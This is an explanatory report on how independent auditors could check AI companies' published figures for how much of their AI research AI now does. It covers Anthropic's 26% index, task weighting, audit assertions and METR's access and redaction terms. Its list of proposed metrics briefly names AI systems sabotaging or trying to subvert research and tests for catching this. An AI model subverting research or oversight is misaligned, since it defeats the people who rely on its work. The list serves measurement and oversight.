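# Verifying AI developers' reported AI research metrics through tool telemetry, logs and third-party audit

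## The figures AI developers publish about their own use of AI

Companies that develop AI now use their own AI systems to do part of the work of building new ones. Several publish AI-use figures, which measure how much of that work AI does, such as the share of new code it wrote or the share of research work it led. The companies calculate almost all of these figures themselves, from internal records that outsiders cannot see. To verify a figure, an independent auditor needs enough access to those records, and to the people and tools behind them, to judge whether the figure is right.

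### What the work consists of

AI research and development is the work of improving AI systems, including their safety and security. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes four activities within it. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and preparing data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that must be monitored for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which inform the next round of ideas.

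Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work more coarsely, into engineering and research. Engineering is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing model training. Research is deciding which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. A published figure for the share of code written by AI therefore covers much of the engineering but very little of the research.

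AI's part in this work has grown in stages. Early chatbots wrote short pieces of code that people copied into their own files. Next came coding agents, AI systems that take a series of actions by themselves, such as editing files. Current agents also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, a little text and access to the machines, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. Anthropic estimates that the job would normally take two to three days. The company says Claude still falls well short of people in choosing which goals to pursue.

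About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report on the company's announcement.

### The published figures

Google and Anthropic have each published figures for the share of their code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite the earnings call on which Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave Google's figure. Anthropic's first figures appeared in the June essay. Newer ones are in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) and Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* both report. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes a figure that Anthropic added in September for AI's share of research work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes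 a later Anthropic report on hiring, which includes the number of hours that agents work.

| Developer | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI generates 50% of new code | Earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025 | Chan and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code | Before February 2025 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code | May 2026 | Anthropic |
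| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions | September 2026 | Rai |
| Anthropic | Code per engineer per day, 8 times the 2024 level | Second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Code per engineer per day, more than 45 times the 2024 level | Third quarter of 2026 | Rai |
| Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | August 2026 | Raj |
| Anthropic | Agents worked 6 times as many hours as the employees directing them | August 2026 | Business Today |
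| Anthropic | Internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, up more than 250-fold | January to September 2026 | Rai |

Each company computed its own figures. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges that several of its operating metrics are based on data from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. According to Infobae, the prospectus also does not define "contribution", so a reader cannot tell whether the 90% is a share of lines, single edits or whole sets of changes. It also does not state how much of Claude's code reaches production without human edits.

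The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which borrows a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic placed 26% of its work at AL4, none at AL5, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a Claude model assigned the levels, working from about 15,000 tasks. Accounts differ on the starting point, which Raj gives as under 1% in February and Soni as 1% in March.

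Two of the other rows are hard to interpret without the underlying records. Code per engineer rose from 8 times the 2024 level to more than 45 times in a single quarter. Part of that rise is probably real, since NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says that code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer had grown about fivefold in six months. But the June essay's figure is for the "typical" engineer, while the prospectus gives an average, which a few people running many agents can pull far above the typical level.

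It is similarly unclear whether the count of agent hours includes idle time. Business Today also reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six-to-one ratio includes that waiting, agents actively work only about 1.2 hours for every human hour.

OpenAI gave an update on its pursuit of automated research in the same month as Anthropic's index, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Unlike Anthropic's, this claim has no percentage to recompute, so an auditor would have to find out which tasks OpenAI tried, how often the system succeeded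 and how much help it had.

### Share of work and acceleration

The share of work that AI does and the pace of AI progress are separate quantities. Acceleration means how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. Take an invented laboratory:

- In January AI does 40% of the work, and the laboratory's models gain 10 points a year on a fixed test.
- In July AI does 80% of the work, and the models still gain 10 points a year.

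The share of code written by AI can double without any acceleration when something outside the automated work sets the pace. At Anthropic, human review of code became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company compared its situation to Amdahl's law, a computing rule about speeding up one part of a process. If that part used to take a fraction *f* of the total time and now runs *s* times faster, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. For example, if writing code used to fill 30% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project runs only about 1.4 times faster, even if AI writes every line. A published share of code does not provide *f*, which is a fraction of time.

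Conversely, Chan and colleagues describe a laboratory that has automated almost everything but still waits on people for one activity, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the share. Capabilities can also improve faster simply because a company trains its models with more computing power.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show how much these measures can differ. The company calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, later estimated that the development of Anthropic's models had sped up about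 1.9-fold, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The figures use different baselines, so they do not strictly contradict one another, but using the rise in code per engineer to measure the acceleration in model development would greatly overstate it.

### Why outsiders want the figures checked

Ghaffary reports that when Anthropic released the 26% figure, it argued that "the public needs more information" as the world considers whether to slow AI development. A government weighing a slowdown would want to know whether the true figure could as easily be 15% or 40%. Chan and colleagues list more routine uses. Policymakers may have to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and where to set regulatory thresholds. Companies also set their own thresholds, such as the one in Anthropic's safety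 policy for AI that compresses "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

A company can gain from publishing a high figure, most obviously when it is raising money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October 2026. By 10 November, the company and its existing shareholders were offering shares worth up to $64.4 billion, at a price that could value Anthropic at about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that its gains compound because Claude helps build its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this loop as the core of the business plan. Anthropic also has a sales motive, because it sells the same coding agent that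 it credits with the work.

National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, may ask a company to substantiate business claims while they review its filing. That review is confidential and does not replace an outsider's recalculation of the 90% figure.

Companies have the opposite incentive with regulators. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A high figure may also bring a company closer to the point where its own policy requires stronger safeguards, or add to public worry about jobs. To protect their reputations, individual researchers might play down AI's part in important decisions. Anthropic's prospectus reflects both pressures. Rai quotes its promise of a faster pace of development and reports its warning that using AI to build AI could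 pose a considerable safety risk.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which pressure is stronger. Anthropic published the 26% figure within a week of an essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and a high number supports that argument too. An auditor therefore has to look for errors in both directions. The auditor can test for overstatement by checking who did the work that the company credited to AI, and for understatement by checking whether the company counted the AI activity that appears in other records.

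### The fourteen metrics of Chan and colleagues

The March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, written largely at the research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics for companies to measure, in four groups. They track how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. The paper also rates how sensitive each metric would be to share.

| Group | Metric | Sensitivity |
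|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI performance on tests of research tasks | Low |
| Experimental | 2. Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | 3. How often oversight catches an AI system told to subvert research | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Low to moderate |
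| Survey | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Low |
| Survey | 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | High |
| Operational | 8. How researchers divide their time | Low to moderate |
| Operational | 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight | Moderate to high |
| Operational | 10. Attempts by AI systems to subvert real research | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high |
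| Organisational | 12. Division of computing power among activities | High |
| Organisational | 13. Computing costs as a share of research spending | Moderate |
| Organisational | 14. What AI systems may do, and with what human approval | Moderate to high |

The paper suggests sharing the sensitive metrics only with a select group, such as third-party auditors or key government decision-makers. Governments could also collect some of them in confidence and publish industry-wide totals. A company might insist on confidentiality for data on how it divides its computing power. A rise in the share used by internal agents would be a useful sign of automation, but the same data would show competitors what resources the company has and how productively it uses them.

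The 14 metrics do not include the share of code written by AI, which Google and Anthropic both publish. Chan and colleagues prefer to combine several indirect measures because no single metric tracks automation perfectly. Computing costs, for instance, may grow as a share of research spending because agents are replacing labour, or because the company has started a bigger training run. These metrics would be no easier to check than a share of code, since companies would collect most of them internally and two companies could define the same category of work differently. The paper proposes that independent third parties corroborate the results, or collect the data themselves under a standard protocol.

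### Records, audits and assurance

Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of record, telemetry and agent traces. Telemetry is usage data that a software tool sends automatically, such as how many sessions a person opened, how many suggested edits they accepted and how many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) they used. An agent trace is a time-ordered record of one agent's run. It includes the instructions the agent received, its calls to the model and to other tools, any further agents it started, and any interventions by a person. Telemetry can show that someone used an AI tool heavily, and a trace can help show whether that person or the agent was directing the work.

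AI systems leave fuller records than people do, which Chan and colleagues consider an advantage for oversight. But figures calculated from logs alone could overstate AI's share of the work, because the time a researcher spends thinking away from the screen is not logged.

An audit is an independent examination of a claim against evidence, using criteria that the parties agree in advance. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the auditor states. "Reasonable" assurance is stronger than "limited" assurance and requires more evidence. An outside reviewer who reads a company's method and finds it sensible has provided neither level of assurance. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. Raj reports that their job will include monitoring key metrics.

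## Turning a published percentage into a claim that can be checked

The auditor's first job is to write the published figure out in full, because a phrase such as "26% of AI research and development" leaves open what the company counted. A full version has six parts:

- The unit is the thing that the company counts, such as a task, an hour or a line of code.
- The numerator is the number of units that the company credits to AI.
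- The denominator is the number of units altogether.
- The period is the range of dates that the figure covers.
- The weights set how much each unit adds to the total.
- The classification rule decides which units go into the numerator.

A change to any of these can alter the figure a lot. Anthropic's published data for August 2026 support four different percentages. Its automation index put 26% of the work at AL4, more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, reports six interactive agent hours for every employee hour, which would put the agents' share of all hours at 86%. That study also covers sales and other non-technical staff, who presumably fall outside an index of AI research, so the denominator changes along with the unit. "Interactive" also needs a definition, since it may exclude agents that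 run with nobody in the session.

### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the index alongside measurements of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew the roughly 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records for July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. It also reports that one Claude model first studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

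The choice of records affects the result because a task can enter the sample only if someone wrote about it. If two researchers settle the next experiment over lunch, there may be no record of it, and a minor bug can be overrepresented if a week-long argument about it on Slack produces dozens of messages. An auditor would want to know whether Anthropic corrected for this, for example by merging all the messages about one task before drawing the sample.

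The hierarchy raises the more basic question of whether the 26% is a share of categories or of tasks. Claude leads about 98 of the 378 finest categories under the first reading, and about 3,900 of the sampled tasks under the second. Neither IT之家 nor the Indian newspaper Mint specifies which Anthropic used, and the two percentages could differ widely. Suppose that 900 of the sampled tasks fall under "fix a failing test" and three under "choose the data for the next model". Counting categories gives the two equal weight, but counting tasks gives the first 300 times the weight of the second.

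Anthropic calls the measurements prototypes, according to IT之家, and says that comparisons between laboratories still need a common method and independent verification. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also recognises the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A Claude model that rates Claude's work may share its blind spots, so the auditor has to test the rater separately. Anthropic also expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down, so the index might fall without any change in what Claude can do.

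### Epoch's scale and the line between AL3 and AL4

The classification rule comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which numbers the levels from 0 to 5 without the letters AL.

| Level | Name | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps to look something up, suggest ideas or tidy a write-up |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
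| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective, and the difficult boundary for Anthropic's headline figure is between AL3 and AL4. Anthropic's percentages imply that at least 64% of the work is at AL3. A slightly more generous rater who moved a tenth of those AL3 tasks up to AL4 would raise the headline figure from 26% to about 32%. A stricter rater who moved a quarter of the AL4 tasks down to AL3 would lower it to about 20%.

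Real tasks will often fall near this boundary. The crash investigation that Anthropic described in June sounds like AL4. But if the engineer had stepped in twice to rule out a wrong theory, one rater might call that course correction, which AL4 allows, and another might call it close direction, which belongs to AL3. A written rule could settle such cases in advance. For example, a task could drop to AL3 once a person has chosen the method for more than one step.

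Supervision also needs a definition. At AL4 a person approves the output, but Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Some of them presumably approve work they haven't read. Such work stays at AL4 if the rule requires only a click on an "approve" button, but if the rule requires evidence of review, the auditor has to decide whether an unread task belongs at AL5, where Anthropic reports nothing.

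Anthropic may also define AL5, the top of the scale, more strictly than Epoch does. Epoch's AL5 allows "little" human involvement, whereas Mint describes Anthropic's as a system that finds the problem, plans, builds and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without a person. A task in which someone only pointed out the problem might therefore reach AL5 on Epoch's wording but stay at AL4 on Anthropic's. The stricter definition would then increase the share at AL4, and "none at AL5" would be less reassuring than it appears.

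### A shared list of tasks

Two developers could each report 26% and mean different things, because each would write its own list of tasks. One might count monitoring a training run as a single task, while the other might count each alert during the run as a separate task. A shared list would give both the same denominator.

Epoch AI proposes such a list, modeled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks that economists use to estimate how far AI could affect employment. O\*NET's own descriptions are too broad for AI research. The first task under "Computer and Information Research Scientists" is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

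Epoch's version has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, is divided into monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy and keeping AI services stable for users, each of which is divided into individual tasks. Epoch split a task further wherever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It decided against arranging the list by stage of model development, partly because a task such as writing experiment code would appear under several stages. This is useful to an auditor because a repeated task would be counted more than once in the denominator of a percentage.

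A company would use the list by matching its own tasks to Epoch's and publishing a level for each one. Anthropic, for example, would group its 378 categories under Epoch's sixty or so. Readers could then see whether two laboratories differed on a specific task, such as deciding which experiment to run next. A single total hides those differences. Epoch AI also suggests sorting internal AI usage logs under the same headings, which would give the auditor a second source to compare with the company's ratings.

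The list alone would not make two totals comparable, because it contains no weights. It also needs testing inside a laboratory. Epoch compiled it from published literature and brainstorming, and the ratings are its own estimates of what current AI can do. Epoch has asked AI researchers to point out missing or badly described tasks.

Any fixed list will also go out of date as AI changes the work. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising key findings, which AI systems may not need if they can communicate in other ways. Automation creates new tasks too, and Wilmers and colleagues describe employees taking up "meta-work", such as building tools to see what their agents are doing. Suppose AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks on an old list, and people have since taken on 20 new tasks of this kind. Updating the list lowers AI's share from 26% to 22% (26 of 120).

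This affects the most striking part of Anthropic's announcement, the rise in AL4 work between February and August. The reported task sample comes from July. If Anthropic applied the July list to February, the February figure leaves out any work that had stopped by July. If it made a new list for each month, some of the rise may come from a change in the mix of tasks. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem with a basket of goods, and the auditor can use one of their remedies, which is to calculate the change with both the old list and the new one and report both results. The choice of list probably can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it might explain later, smaller changes.

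### Counting tasks and counting hours

Even with a perfect task list and a perfect rater, the percentage depends on how the tasks are weighted. For example, a hypothetical laboratory might have 100 tasks that would take a skilled person different amounts of time without AI.

| Time per task | Tasks | Hours in total | Tasks that AI leads | Hours in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
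| 8 hours | 30 | 240 | 2 | 16 |
| 40 hours | 10 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 700 | 26 | 40 |

AI leads 26% of the tasks by count, but about 6% of the work by hours (40 out of 700). Both shares are calculated as Σ*wᵢaᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, where *aᵢ* is 1 if AI leads task *i* and 0 if it does not. The weight *wᵢ* is 1 for every task when measuring by count, and the task's hours when measuring by hours.

The share by hours can also be higher than the share by count. If AI led the ten longest tasks and 16 of the eight-hour ones, its share would still be 26% by count but 75% by hours. If it led only one-hour tasks, its share by hours would be just under 4%. So for this laboratory, a reader who knows only the 26% knows very little about how much of the work AI leads. In practice, a count probably gives the higher figure, because AI systems tend to manage short tasks more reliably than long ones.

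The Mint and IT之家 accounts of the index do not give its weights, so the 26% cannot be assumed to be a share of working time. An auditor with access to the task list could calculate the figure both by number of tasks and by hours, and ask the company to publish both results.

The laboratory also has to define hours. If it weights each task by the time its staff actually spend, automated work almost disappears from the figure. Suppose a person can supervise an AI-led task in a tenth of the time it would take to do it. The 40 hours shrink to 4, the total falls to 664, and AI's share drops to 0.6%, although AI is doing the same work as before. Weighting tasks by the time an unaided person would need avoids this problem, but somebody has to estimate that time. Anthropic's "two to three days" for the crash investigation is such an estimate, and no log can confirm it.

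Hours are also a poor guide to importance. Deciding which model to train next may take an afternoon and commit months of computing time, yet weighting by hours would count that decision less than a week of routine data cleaning. Chan and colleagues' separate metric for AI's part in high-stakes decisions would cover such choices, and an auditor could report it alongside the weighted share.

### Writing the claim down

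With these points in view, the auditor can set out what Anthropic's figure still needs.

| Part | Reported description | Point to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Model-development tasks | Where one task ends and the next begins |
| Numerator | Work at AL4 | Whether it counts sampled tasks or categories |
| Denominator | Tasks from Slack and other internal records | How to treat work that left no record |
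| Period | Tasks from July, levels for August | Which dates apply, and how the company measured February |
| Weights | None in the accounts by Mint and IT之家 | Equal weights, hours or something else |
| Classification rule | Epoch's six levels, applied by a Claude model | Written guidance for cases near a boundary |

In its finished claim, the company might state that between 1 and 31 August 2026 its research staff and their agents completed a given number of tasks, all of which appear on a dated list. It would add that 26% of those tasks, each counted once, met the definition of AL4 in a rating guide it had fixed before the month began. Two auditors working separately from that description should get nearly the same number, and if they don't, the description is still incomplete.

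### Five assertions to test

Financial auditors test a figure such as annual sales by dividing it into narrower claims, called assertions, because each can be wrong in a different way and needs its own evidence. Five of these assertions adapt well to AI-use figures.

| Assertion | In company accounts | In an AI-use figure | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Every recorded sale took place | Every listed task took place and was AI research | An agent crashed at the start, but the list shows a finished task |
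| Completeness | No sale is missing | No task is missing | Researchers chose an experiment in a meeting that nobody recorded |
| Accuracy | The amounts are right | The weights and arithmetic are right | Someone entered an eight-hour task as 40 hours |
| Cut-off | Each sale is in the right year | Each task is in the right period | A task that ran from 31 August to 2 September counts in both months |
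| Classification | Each sale is in the right account | Each task has the right level | A person directed every step, but the rater chose AL4 |

The cut-off date matters more here than its place in the table suggests, because a few days can make a visible difference when a share is rising as fast as Anthropic's. A rise from 1% to 26% over six months averages about four percentage points a month, so a company that included the first week of September in its August figure could raise that figure by close to a point.

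### Which way to test

The direction of a test depends on the error the auditor suspects. To find out whether a shop has overstated its sales, the auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and looks for the order, delivery note and payment behind each one, which an invented sale will lack. To find out whether the shop has understated its sales, the auditor starts with delivery notes and checks that each one reached the ledger. Starting from the ledger would not work here, because a sample of ledger entries can't include a sale that was never entered.

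The same reasoning applies to AI-use figures. If the auditor suspects that a company has overstated AI's role, they start with tasks the company placed at AL4 and work back to the agent traces, messages and code, which may show that a person did the work or that the task never happened. If the auditor suspects understatement, they start with records the company did not use to build the figure, such as the list of runs on its agent platform, and check whether a sample of those runs appears in the task list, and at what level. The auditor also needs to sample the AL3 tasks, because a sample of AL4 tasks will never include an AI-led task that the rater placed too low.

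A percentage can be wrong in its denominator as well as its numerator. Suppose a company correctly finds that AI led 26 of its 100 listed tasks, but the list omits 30 tasks that people did without AI. The true share is 26 out of 130, or 20%. All 26 tasks would pass a check against the records, but the reported 26% would still be too high. To find the error, the auditor has to start from evidence of human work, such as calendars, experiment proposals and project tickets, and check whether those tasks are on the list. Such omissions are likely because people leave sparser records than agents do.

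The opposite error is also possible. If 20 of the 100 listed tasks were office chores unrelated to AI research, and people did all 20, the true share would be 26 out of 80, or about 33%. To find this error, the auditor checks whether each human task on the list belongs there. Checking for both errors therefore requires two samples, one from the company's list and one from records outside it.

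## Agreeing what the auditor may see, keep and publish

The auditor needs access to the company's systems to draw a sample from outside the company's list. The two sides therefore sign an access agreement before testing starts. It settles which records the auditor can open, where those records stay, who pays, and how much of the result the public will see. These terms are easier to agree on before either side knows what the audit will find.

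### Two agreements at Anthropic

METR has worked at Anthropic under two very different sets of terms. In spring 2026, it reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. This led to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. From August to October, METR did a much wider study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which led to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's commentary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives further details of the second study, as does Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length.

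| Term | February Risk Report review | August to October assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 6 March to 27 April | 12 August to 29 October |
| METR staff | A small team | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people |
| Material | A non-public supplement and answers to questions | Internal data on models, computing power, staffing, code and agent spending |
| Contact with Anthropic staff | A joint Slack channel | About 15 interviews, and frequent meetings with two researchers |
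| Anthropic's control over publication | Redaction, and a general veto | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Redactions made | None | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| METR's right to disclose redactions | Yes | Yes, including whether findings depended on them |

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness unless readers also know how much the auditor saw. The spring review had no redactions, but Anthropic had less to remove because it had shared much less than in the autumn, when METR held figures that competitors would very much like to have. In the spring, METR found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only after drawing on evidence from elsewhere.

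### Raw records or prepared extracts

An auditor checking Anthropic's 26% figure would want the list of 15,000 tasks, the messages and documents behind it, the level Claude gave each task, and the records of runs on the agent platform.

The company could prepare an extract of all this, which would be quick to read and would keep the auditor away from unrelated secrets. But the company would choose what goes into it. In the spring review, for example, much of Anthropic's case relied on a survey of 16 employees. Five first gave answers suggesting the model might be more capable than Anthropic had concluded, and the company contacted them to clarify. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

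An auditor with query rights writes the searches and can look for work that the list left out. A company may be reluctant to let an outsider search freely through systems that also hold the designs of unreleased models. As a compromise, the auditor can write each query and watch a company engineer run it. The auditor then compares the number of results with a total from another system, such as the bill for the agents' computing time.

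Mowshowitz quotes a list of the data METR received in the autumn. Several items are useful for checking AI-use figures, including lines of code and pull requests (proposals to merge code) for the whole company and some research teams, spending on agents over time, and staff surveys by team. Anthropic redacted the more detailed description of the data, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR searched the underlying records or received finished totals. An auditor can use a monthly total of pull requests to check the company's arithmetic, but needs to open individual requests to check who wrote the code.

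Interviews fill some of the gaps in written records, such as an experiment that two researchers agreed on over lunch. METR's interviews had a wide scope that was fixed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive topics. Excluding topics is reasonable if the agreement names them, since a reader can then see what the auditor did not discuss. The auditor should choose whom to interview, because the company could otherwise pick its most enthusiastic users of AI.

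Company staff can also help with the analysis. METR believed the two researchers it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else about measuring the acceleration of AI research, and they collected data, analysed it and gave feedback. An outsider would take months to learn what they know. But the check becomes less independent as staff do more of the analysis, so the agreement should let the auditor repeat at least the main calculations from the source records.

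### Where the records stay, and for how long

Companies have good reason to keep raw records on their own machines, because an auditor who copies agent traces from several AI developers becomes an attractive target for thieves. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

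METR also limits what its own staff can see by sorting information into six confidentiality levels (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but cannot remove it, which is a reason to leave the raw records with the company.

If the auditor works on a company laptop, the company can see what they open, and someone could find out which tasks are in the sample and alter the records behind them. The agreement can reduce this risk by requiring the company to hand over a final, dated task list before the auditor draws the sample. The auditor should also keep their own notes, the identifiers of the sampled tasks and the results of each test, so that they can still defend their conclusion after the company has closed their account.

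Companies routinely delete old logs, so the agreement needs a date from which the company must keep all relevant records. An auditor who arrives in November to check an August figure may find that the agent traces have already been deleted. The duty to keep records should begin no later than when the company publishes the figure, and last until any dispute about the audit is over.

The length of the visit limits how much the auditor can test. METR's autumn assessment took about 28 person-weeks (2.5 people for a little over 11 weeks). If an auditor needs an hour to trace one task through its messages, code and agent runs, one person could feasibly check a sample of 300 tasks in about eight weeks, but checking all 15,000 would take about 375. A fixed visit also gives the company time to prepare, whereas an auditor with continuing access could watch the company compile its next figure.

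### Payment and other ties

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations, though AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly for data analysis.

An unpaid auditor has no fee to lose by reporting bad news. But donations may not cover regular audits of every large developer, and fees from companies would. Companies pay for the audits of their financial accounts, which tempts them to hire whichever firm is least troublesome. An agreement can weaken that temptation by fixing the fee in advance, making it payable whatever the result, and appointing the auditor for several years.

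An auditor's ties to a developer can be personal as well as financial. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers the problem much wider. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

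The rules for accountants would be hard to apply here, because few people outside the AI companies and their social circle have the necessary skills. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for both expertise and independence, and rules out evaluators who hold the company's shares. An agreement could also bar the auditor's staff from taking a job at the company for a year after the audit.

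METR also noted that its willingness to criticise Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. An organisation whose work depends on access may worry more about losing it than about losing a fee. The developer could ease this worry by promising access for the next audit before the auditor reports on the current one.

### Drafts, vetoes and redactions

A company should see a draft of the review because auditors make mistakes about systems that are new to them. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and by 27 April it had written two versions of the review. The original criticised Anthropic for reporting that none of the 16 people surveyed believed its model met a certain threshold, when one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it left the criticism out of the updated version.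 METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original to readers.

The same approach would work for an AI-use figure. If a draft audit persuades a company to lower its figure from 26% to 22%, the final report should give both. Otherwise, readers would not learn that the company's own method had produced the wrong number. The agreement should also set a deadline for the company's reply to the draft, or the company could delay the report by not replying.

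A veto is far more damaging than a right of reply. Suppose auditors complete ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and companies veto two of the three. The public sees eight reviews, only one unfavourable, and concludes that problems are rare. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review in the spring, but METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. METR accepted the veto because the process was a pilot and a company might have refused to take part without one. It wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

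The harm a redaction right does depends on its scope and on what the auditor may disclose about its use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public evidence. The companies could approve which of that evidence appeared in public but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know that the missing material would probably not change the result.

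An auditor can also judge the redactions. METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the company's redactions justified on balance.

In the autumn assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on that material. METR linked these two rights to the approach to risk assessment it had published on 14 October. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they cover.

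### The argument over the autumn redactions

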